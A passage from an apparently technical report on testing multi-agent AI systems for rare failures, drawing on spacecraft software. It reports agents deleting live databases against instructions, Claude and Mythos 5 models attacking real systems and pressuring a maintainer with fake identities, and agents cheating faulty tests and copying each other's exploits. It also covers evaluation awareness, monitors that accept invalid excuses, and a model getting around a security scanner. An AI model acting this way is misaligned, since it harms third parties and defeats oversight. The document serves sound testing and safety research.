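Both differences strengthen the case for checks outside the model. On Earth Observing-1, the executive's automatically generated checks were derived from the planner's model and contained the same mistakes. The separate safety monitor used in ground tests read only the final commands, so it could catch dangerous ones whichever part was at fault. The same kind of check works on an agent's commands because it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at them.

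Language models also vary from run to run. A fixed seed and a controlled scheduler can make a planner and its executive repeatable, but controlling an agent's harness in this way does not stop the model from producing a different reply. Rabanser and colleagues still saw outcomes vary after turning off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Deterministic simulation and tests at boundaries are therefore less informative for agents, because a pass at one point is weaker evidence about the next attempt. Good records are more valuable, because developers who save every model reply can feed them back through the harness and reproduce a harness fault without needing the model to repeat them.

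A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which no onboard planner has done. When that is possible, a clean test record is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment, and the testbed has to match deployment in anything that might reveal the test.

Finally, many agents run on copies of one model and share its flaws. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a vote among identical copies should offer even less protection. Independent safeguards are therefore more important for these agents, although a copy in a different role can be useful, as an experiment with an AI reviewer shows below.

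Many of the failures described below were common in particular situations, but those situations were rare or missing from tests. In this respect the failures resemble Starliner's clock error more than Remote Agent's deadlock, which did not occur in thousands of runs through the faulty code. The spacecraft record is most useful for understanding faults in harnesses and coordination. It helps somewhat with agents that have false information about their surroundings, but is almost no help with agents that follow a rule in one context and break it in another.

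### Races and deadlocks between agents

When several agents share a document, one can erase another's work without either making a mistake. Suppose two agents read version 7 of a project plan. One adds a deadline and saves the plan. The other then saves its own copy, which has a new budget but no deadline. Programmers call this a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the underlying race condition as two agents reading the same version, preparing changes, and both saving without rereading after the first save. According to the paper, the popular agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no rules about which agent may write to such shared text.

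Like Remote Agent's faulty thread, the agent with the new budget acts on information that was correct when it looked. But the gap between looking and acting is much longer for a language model, which may take half a minute to write a change. If two agents each make one such change at a random time in the same hour, they overlap about once in 60 times. In the office example, the order of events that caused the failure occurred about once in 1,200 pages. Races between agents may therefore be easier to find in tests, if the tests let agents work at the same time and check whether any work has disappeared.

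S-Bus prevents lost updates by rejecting a change if the current version is newer than the one the agent read. Databases have long used this method. S-Bus guarantees this protection only for reads it can observe.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested a different coordination problem, the dining philosophers, which computer scientists have used since 1965 to explain deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on the left, nobody can eat. Copies of the same language model played the philosophers. On each turn, a copy could take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down or wait. An episode lasted at most 30 turns, and each condition had 20 or 30 episodes.

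| Model in all five seats | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Every model did worse than random moves when all seats acted at once, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be chance. Identical copies of a model in identical situations tend to make the same move, which causes deadlock, and random moves break that pattern. The simulated table contained no randomness, so the differences between episodes came from the models.

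"Deadlock" has a looser meaning here than in the account of Deep Space 1. An episode counted as a deadlock if, at the end of any turn, every fork was taken and no philosopher held two, even though one could still have put a fork down. It also counted if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. This second rule explains much of Claude's result when the seats acted in turn, because Claude often chose to wait.

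Three of the five models had no deadlocks when the seats acted in turn, so a tester who ran only that case would have badly misjudged what happened when the seats acted together. After the surprise search on Deep Space 1, Bernard and colleagues argued that confidence in the parts can support confidence in the whole. In this experiment, it clearly did not. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also warns that a group of agents can fail in ways that none of its members does.

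Hasan and BusiReddyGari then used Gemini 2.5 Flash for every philosopher and varied the rules. One exchange of messages before each move barely helped (87% of episodes deadlocked). There were no deadlocks in 20 episodes with three exchanges, or in 20 with instructions that told half the philosophers to reach left first and the other half to reach right. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is still consistent with a deadlock rate of up to 14%. With ten philosophers, the rate fell to 10%, but this is partly an effect of the measure, since all ten forks are less likely to be in use at once. Code in the harness that handed out the forks in a safe order could guarantee that no deadlock occurs, which instructions to a language model cannot do.

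A second study of the same puzzle, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), found that the open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes, with or without extra training. Four commercial models and another open model stayed below 54%. The study also calculated a numerical reward for each episode, which could be high even when no philosopher had eaten, so a test oracle based on that reward would have passed some failed episodes.

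Puzzles show that coordination can fail, but not how often it fails in real work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic tasks. They collected 1,642 records of agents at work in seven frameworks and, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. An earlier version of the study, with five frameworks and 150 tasks, found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problems, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers also expect that better language models won't be enough on their own.

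Most of these failures resemble organizational mistakes more than race conditions between threads. Their exact causes are uncertain because a language model labelled the records, and *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that such AI judges can disagree about why the same run failed. It also found that failed runs often finish without an error message. Remote Agent's executive also stopped without one.

Rare timing faults are probably underrepresented in this literature. *When Agents Fail* (2026), for example, collected bugs from public posts on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face, where people are less likely to describe an intermittent race condition they can't reproduce.

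The lessons of Deep Space 1 apply to harnesses almost unchanged, because a harness is ordinary concurrent code. Developers can replace the language model with a short program that returns prepared replies, then use model checking or a controlled scheduler to search the possible orders of events. A language model might do some of this work. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites evidence that leading models reliably find races and deadlocks in small programs. Its own agent had a harder task, because it had to choose what to examine from about 406,000 lines of code, and the order of events was recorded only in the state of the running system. Deep Space 1's engineers needed the same kind of runtime information, and got it by querying the executive to find out what each process was waiting for.

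### Agents with false information

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro quotes the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

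Several things had to go wrong together for the deletion to happen. SmarterX reports that the agent found an access key in a file unrelated to its task. The key was created for a small job but gave control over the whole account. The provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and no software checked whether the data was live. Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked.

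Testing this agent would probably not have revealed the danger unless the testers had left a powerful key in a stray file and then broken a credential. The failure followed a rare path in the same sense as Remote Agent's, because it required a combination of events that nobody thought to try.

Crane's account comes from the injured party, and it can't establish why the model chose the deletion. But the missing safeguards mattered whatever its reasoning. In June 2005 the planner on Earth Observing-1 mistakenly left the spacecraft's camera covers open, and the executive checked their actual position before a turn and closed them. PocketOS had no equivalent check between the agent's request and the deletion, though a key that worked only in the test environment would have prevented it.

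Other users have described similar losses. Jason Lemkin, a Replit user, posted that the company's agent wiped a live database in July 2025 during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the live systems and backups of Alexey Grigorev's education site during a server move. These accounts show that such losses can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because people seldom write about migrations that go well.

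Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the live internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents.

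These incidents are the closest match to the spacecraft failures involving bad data. DART steered correctly for a position it was not in, and Claude carried out attacks that would have been acceptable in the simulation the instructions described. The four incidents were also not independent, because the tests came from the same partner.

The four incidents were difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that set. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because the wider search deliberately included all sorts of transcripts, most of which the first scan did not flag for closer review.

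False information explains how these attacks began, but that does not show that correct information would have stopped them. We would expect it to have stopped them if the comparison with DART held completely.

### The UK institute's test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 while giving agents a difficult security challenge inside a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

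Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate is high, but the runs were not independent trials, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents behaved the same way in some correctly configured runs.

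Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this false belief explained its conduct. During a long task, the harness periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs with each edited summary, they let the model carry on with its task, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In others, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

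With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task, it attacked anyway, and with all 16 edits it did so in every run. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack stopped all but 3 of 25 attacks.

Better data would have given DART a better course, but it made little difference to Mythos 5, so a false belief can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning favoured whichever conclusion let it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. They acknowledge that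 their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they had no access to details of the model's training.

All the models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where their own answers described the attack as harmful. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, it is good evidence that interviewing a language model cannot replace the kind of review that developers give a planner's domain model. The planner uses the same entries in flight that developers review, whereas a language model's answer to a question is separate from its behaviour during a task.

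The researchers built 100 simulated security challenges and ran eight models on them to see whether the incident was a one-off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model held back, they noted the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
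| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros in the table, but for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly treated an attack as forbidden, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack where attacking is easier. A pass-or-fail test records the same result for both. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were made up. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also showed more signs of recognising the test.

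Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept an invalid excuse, and that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic for this reason. Earth Observing-1's executive had the same problem with checks derived from the planner's model. In both cases, the check relies on a premise it should be testing. AISI's alarm came from general security monitoring that detected unusual network traffic, so it did not depend on the agent's explanation.

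### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change their behavior after seeing what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

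Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures overstate the effect of the example. Live teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, and some problems were probably easier to cheat on than others. The team instructions also stated that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they had no teammates' work to see. An experiment in which Vaid planted the record provides a better comparison. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86%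 for the older gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

Agents seem to have copied the code both because they took its label as permission and because they found a working method in the record. They copied the same code much more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label, which supports the idea of permission. But most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected", so the method mattered too.

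In one experiment, a copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions in place of the automatic check. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so sharing a model with the workers did not make it a poor reviewer. But the harness still passed each cheat on to the next worker in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw one copied it, even though the reviewer's rejection was almost always attached.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the code had no label, while 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted". Vaid recommends that systems label work "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests.

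We can learn almost nothing about this from spacecraft. The constraints in CASPER, the planner on Earth Observing-1, would have stayed the same even if it had received a rule-breaking plan from another planner. The closest lesson is about the test oracle. A faulty oracle on a spacecraft lets a bad plan through, but in Vaid's teams the oracle's verdict also became part of the next agent's input and made further cheating more likely.

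Testing agents one at a time can miss this danger even if it measures their conduct accurately. Suppose an agent working alone cheats once in a thousand tasks. If each agent in a team of 256 does one task, there is a 23% chance that at least one cheats, and the others may then copy it.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheating has also started unprompted in a larger system. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a flaw in the automatic grader. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

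It is hard to tell from such incidents how much the agents influenced each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another group, whose agents shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The Foundation applies similar reasoning to AISI's incident. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

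The size of the effect still depends heavily on the task. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If those had been the only tests and had been independent, the formula for clean runs would have put the rate of cheating at no more than 0.1%.

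## How can AI agents be tested for rare paths before release?

Suppose an online shop uses two AI agents to answer customers. Both take tickets from the same queue and look up purchases in the same database. A customer whose £30 kettle arrived broken complains by email and then by chat, which creates two tickets. Agent 1 takes the email ticket and Agent 2 the chat ticket. Each looks up the purchase, sees no refund, pays £30 and closes its ticket. The customer receives £60, although both agents followed their instructions.

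If Agent 2 had started after Agent 1 finished, it would have seen the refund and paid nothing. Tests that give the agents one ticket at a time therefore can't reveal the fault. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared data, so published lists of agent failures mostly omit such faults. Benchmarks also tend to report one overall success rate, which, as *Position* (2026) points out, doesn't distinguish agents that lack the ability to do a task from agents that interfere with each other.

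### Replaying tool calls in a different order

Each agent in the shop makes four tool calls: it takes a ticket, looks up the purchase, pays the refund and closes the ticket. A tester can run each agent alone, starting from the same copy of the database, and record its calls and the replies. A test program then merges the two recordings in every possible order. In 36 of the 70 orders, both agents look up the purchase before either has paid, so the customer receives two refunds.

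The tester doesn't have to run the language models again for those 36 orders, because each agent receives the same information as when it worked alone, so its recorded decision still applies. In the other 34, one agent looks up the purchase after the other has paid. The lookup returns a different result, so the tester needs a new reply from the model.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that does something similar for a single agent. It saves every tool reply from a real run, then runs the agent again with one reply altered. The agent gets the saved replies as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once it does something different, its later calls go to the real tools. Replaying the calls of several agents in every order is a proposal by analogy with CHESS, which controls the order in which threads run in ordinary programs. The dining philosophers experiments do show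 that order matters for agents.

The replays take seconds for two agents, but three agents with four calls each have 34,650 possible orders. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that one commercial system coordinates up to a hundred agents on a job. Testers can save effort by reordering only the calls that affect another agent. In the shop example, these are the lookup and the payment, which leaves six orders, four of them faulty. With many agents, testers would have to choose orders at random.

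### Testing the harness without the model

The tester can also replace each language model with a short program that always asks for the refund. If the customer still receives £60, the harness allows the double payment regardless of the model. The best repair is also in the harness, which can check for an earlier refund and pay in a single step that the other agent cannot interrupt. Remote Agent's executive lacked this kind of critical section.

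A run without a model takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing. The tester can repeat it thousands of times under a scheduler that guarantees a minimum chance of finding an ordering fault, or use a model checker to search a simplified version completely. *S-Bus*, the system that rejects changes based on an out-of-date version of shared text, provides evidence for this approach. A model checker searched all 20.8 million states of its design with three agents, but only a reduced version with four. In separate trials, the running system saved 884,110 changes without a case of the main type of corruption the study looked for. By the formula for clean runs, this is consistent with a rate of up to about three in a million.

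To test how the language model will respond to what it reads, which a harness test can't show, the tester gives it a purchase with a refund already recorded. The tester then repeats the refund request many times and counts how often the model issues a second refund.

### Delays, duplicates, lost messages and stale reads

Some events are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes in its study of communication between agents. Testers therefore cause them on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. A small program between the agents and their tools passes most messages on unchanged and interferes with a few:

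| Fault | How the tester causes it | What might happen in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds back the reply to a payment for a minute | The agent assumes the payment failed and pays again |
| Duplicate | Delivers one ticket to both agents | Both agents pay |
| Lost message | Makes the payment but drops the confirmation | The agent pays again, or waits forever |
| Stale read | Returns the purchase record from five minutes ago | The agent misses a recent refund |

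The lost message resembles the missing confirmation that stopped Deep Space 1's engine start-up. Stale reads also occur in existing agents. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) describes bugs in which an agent's surroundings change after it captures their state, so its next action no longer fits them.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a fault injector for agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Developers can add it without changing the agent or its tools. It reads each call, forwards or alters the reply, and records what it did. A seed determines which faults it injects, so a tester can repeat them. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also injects faults into calls to the language model and into messages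 between agents. It marks each fault in the record of the run, which helps the tester trace a wrong result to its cause.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. Most failures were silent, meaning that the agent confidently used incorrect data instead of crashing. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, but after stale data it stayed at 30% or 40% whatever remedy they tried. This makes sense because a timeout is a visible error, while an old record looks the same as a current one. A more capable model may not solve the problem either, since the study of the protocol injector concludes that larger models did not tolerate faults better.

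In the shop, retrying a refund could pay the customer twice, since the first payment may have gone through. The usual protection is to make payments idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. If each request carries the purchase number, the payment service can reject a second refund. But the agent still needs to find out whether the first payment succeeded before it answers the customer. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) uses fault injection to study this problem in agents' tool actions.

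Fault injection also greatly reduces the testing needed to estimate how often a rare failure will occur. Suppose one read in 10,000 is stale, according to the shop's logs, and the agent mishandles two-thirds of stale reads in injection tests. Then about one read in 15,000 leads to a mistake. Ordinary testing would need about 45,000 reads for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, but a few dozen injected faults are enough to give a rough estimate of the share of stale reads the agent mishandles. The estimate depends on the injected faults being similar to the real ones.

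An agent's success rate in a fault-injection test does not by itself predict its success rate after release, because the test can produce faults far more often than most real services would. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at each tool step with a probability of up to 50%. Even at 10%, a run of ten steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault.

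Testers also need to check that the injected fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the injector waited for a suitable tool call, which never came in 226 of 1,920 trials. The researchers excluded those trials, which would otherwise have counted as evidence that agents could handle a fault they had never met. The faults also came early, typically at the third call, so the results may not apply to a fault near the end of a long task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) ran each configuration only twice, which is too few runs to find an unusual response to a fault.

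### Checking the simulated tools

The shop can't test refunds with real money, so it needs a simulated payment service. It may also use a simulated database that always returns the newest data, while the real one sometimes reads from a copy that is a second behind. Stale reads could then never occur in testing, much as Earth Observing-1's simulated transceiver never gave an "off" reading.

To check a simulator, testers can record requests to the real tools, along with the replies, errors and delays. They then send the same requests to the simulator and investigate every difference. A reply that never varies in the simulator is especially suspect. Requests that only read data are usually easy and safe to copy, but checking payments may require a special account or a few small real transactions.

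A mismatch between the test environment and the real one can make forecasts of rare behavior much less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute this error mainly to such a mismatch. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the software that generated the replies more than the simulated tools, and say they have since corrected it.

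They then tried to make simulated tools more realistic for coding agents, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI employees. A language model wrote the reply each tool would have given. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool replies, and live services that it could read but not change. To measure realism, the researchers asked another model to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

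This result suggests that the replies looked realistic, but it doesn't establish that they were correct. The researchers had also adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool this type of judge. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so a judge based on a different model might notice more. A simulated database that never returns old data could pass the same test, because each reply would look normal. Comparing replies to identical requests is a better way to find that mistake.

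### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test misleading even if the tools are perfect. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. A separate copy of the model read each record and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", reasoning about how others will oversee or score its work.

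| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The copy classified traditional tests almost perfectly, which shows that they contain enough clues to identify them as tests. Many clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". However, the copy was explicitly told to look for clues, so its accuracy does not show that the model noticed them while working. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of that, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. How often the model recognised these tests while working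 is therefore uncertain.

Evaluation awareness may also rise during training. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared early and late versions of one OpenAI model from the same training run. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. In another model, some training meant to improve alignment had at least doubled the rate.

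Better test results are hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, and that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the decline.

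In the shop, an agent could easily tell that it was being tested if customers were called "Test User 1" and every purchase cost exactly £10. The testers can replace these with realistic details, then have a separate copy of the model classify a mixture of test tickets and real ones. This takes only one extra model call per ticket. If the copy can tell them apart, the test tickets need more work. Even if it can't, the agent might still recognise something that the copy missed.

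### Past conversations as tests

The simplest way for the shop to get realistic tickets is to give last month's to the new model, as OpenAI does with past ChatGPT conversations. The table above shows that the model treated those conversations almost exactly like real use.

The method can find problems nobody has listed beforehand. OpenAI's researchers looked back at GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that an automated review of the simulated conversations would have caught the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

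The method predicted the direction of large changes in known problems correctly 92% of the time. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was useful mainly for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. It also costs a lot to run at this scale, since the study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

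Researchers outside OpenAI can use public conversations instead. When the OpenAI team tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside team could therefore still learn something about which problems are common.

Testing on past conversations is less suited to rare paths, because a sample may not contain them. The method also regenerates only the next reply in one conversation. To reproduce the double refund, the shop would have to replay both of the customer's tickets together, with their original timing and the real harness. It could then inject delays to see what would have happened if the tickets had arrived closer together. This combination is a proposal, based on an analogy with replaying recorded calls.

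### Searching for failures

Instead of sampling, testers can use a program to search for situations that cause failures. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tries to bring out bad behaviour in another. A tester describes a situation in ordinary language. The auditor plays the user, simulates the tools' replies, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. Another model then scores the transcript.

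Anthropic first used Petri with 111 such descriptions on 14 models and found cases of deception and attempts to escape oversight. More surprisingly, some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, takes a single behaviour and generates many situations to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic tried it on models set up to have ten different quirks, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. Trials with known answers like these test the audit itself. Without them, it is unclear whether an audit that finds nothing reflects a good model or a poor search.

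Both tools call several models for every conversation, so they cost more than a fixed set of questions. Their main weaknesses are that the auditor may invent tool replies that are wrong or reveal the test, the scoring model may overlook a harmful action, and people still choose most of the starting points. For the shop, Petri could show that an agent pays refunds to customers who threaten it. It would probably miss the double refund, because the auditor talks to one agent and can't control when the other acts. Giving the auditor that control, by analogy with CHESS, would be a reasonable extension, but it would require changing the harness.

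An automated search can also miss records that nobody gives it. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to do its first scan for unauthorised access, and found the gap in that scan only while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A complete list of test runs, compiled without the agent, would have been a useful check.

A search finds examples of failures but does not directly estimate how often they occur, because it is designed to find unusual situations. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour from a sample of queries can help estimate this frequency if the sample resembles real use.

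### Judging runs independently

After the double refund, both agents would truthfully report that they had resolved their tickets, so a test that relied on their reports would pass. The shop should have a separate program read the payment records and check that the refunds for each purchase do not exceed its price. It should also look for unanswered tickets, because a check that examines only actions can miss a failure to act. The safety monitor for Earth Observing-1 had nothing to reject when the software wrongly did nothing.

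*CoAgent* describes a standard for multiple agents called serializability. Whatever order the agents' steps run in, the result must match what would have happened if the agents had worked one after another. In the shop, either agent could go first, and both sequences end with one £30 refund, so a result with two refunds fails. With this standard, testers don't have to list every possible mistake, but they still need to check that the sequential results are correct.

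There is good evidence against relying on agents' own reports. In the S-Bus experiments, these reports claimed too much in 32% of cases according to an AI judge and 49% according to a human. Two AI judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mazumder and Lia use fixed rules to decide whether a run passed, and use a language model only for labels that need interpretation, which they compare with human labels. This division is sensible because fixed rules take little compute and an agent's explanation for a failure can't change their result.

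A run's final state does not always show why an agent failed. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same result even though the agents had different information. Suppose Agent 2 receives an old purchase record and pays a second refund. If a later tool reply mentioned the earlier refund, the agent overlooked available evidence, but if no reply mentioned it, the system needs a better database or payment check. Testers therefore need to record what information each agent had available before it acted.

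### Retesting after every change

A new model, a reworded instruction or an updated tool can each change how the shop's agents behave. The developers should record the exact version of every part with each test result, and keep a set of tests to rerun after any change. The harness tests need few resources, so they can run every time. If a tool changes, the developers also have to compare the simulator with the real tool again, and if the model or its instructions change, they have to rerun the behaviour tests.

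Some changes come from outside. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* includes "schema drift" among its injected faults, in which a tool starts to expect or return data in a different format. A payment company could cause this without telling the shop. OpenAI's data also suggest that behaviour changes between model releases. The rate of a typical type of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions may explain part of this variation, so it is unclear how much came from changes in what users asked.

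Small changes in a failure rate take many runs to detect. If a new instruction raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the shop needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It can reduce this number by testing both versions on the same tickets and faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* does this by sharing seeds across the methods it compares. AgentCheck repeats the same fault after a repair, so the developer can see whether that failure is gone.

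Developers can also build tests from incidents that occur in use. OpenAI describes an internal model that took a series of steps, each acceptable-looking by itself, to get around a security scanner. The company paused the model's internal deployment and turned this and similar incidents into tests. Such tests catch a known failure if it returns, but a model that passes them may still find a different way around a safeguard.

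### Staged release, monitoring and halting

No set of tests will find every failure, so the shop can also limit the damage from those that remain. For the first few weeks, employees could approve every refund. The agents might then issue small refunds without approval on 1% of tickets, and take on more if nothing goes wrong.

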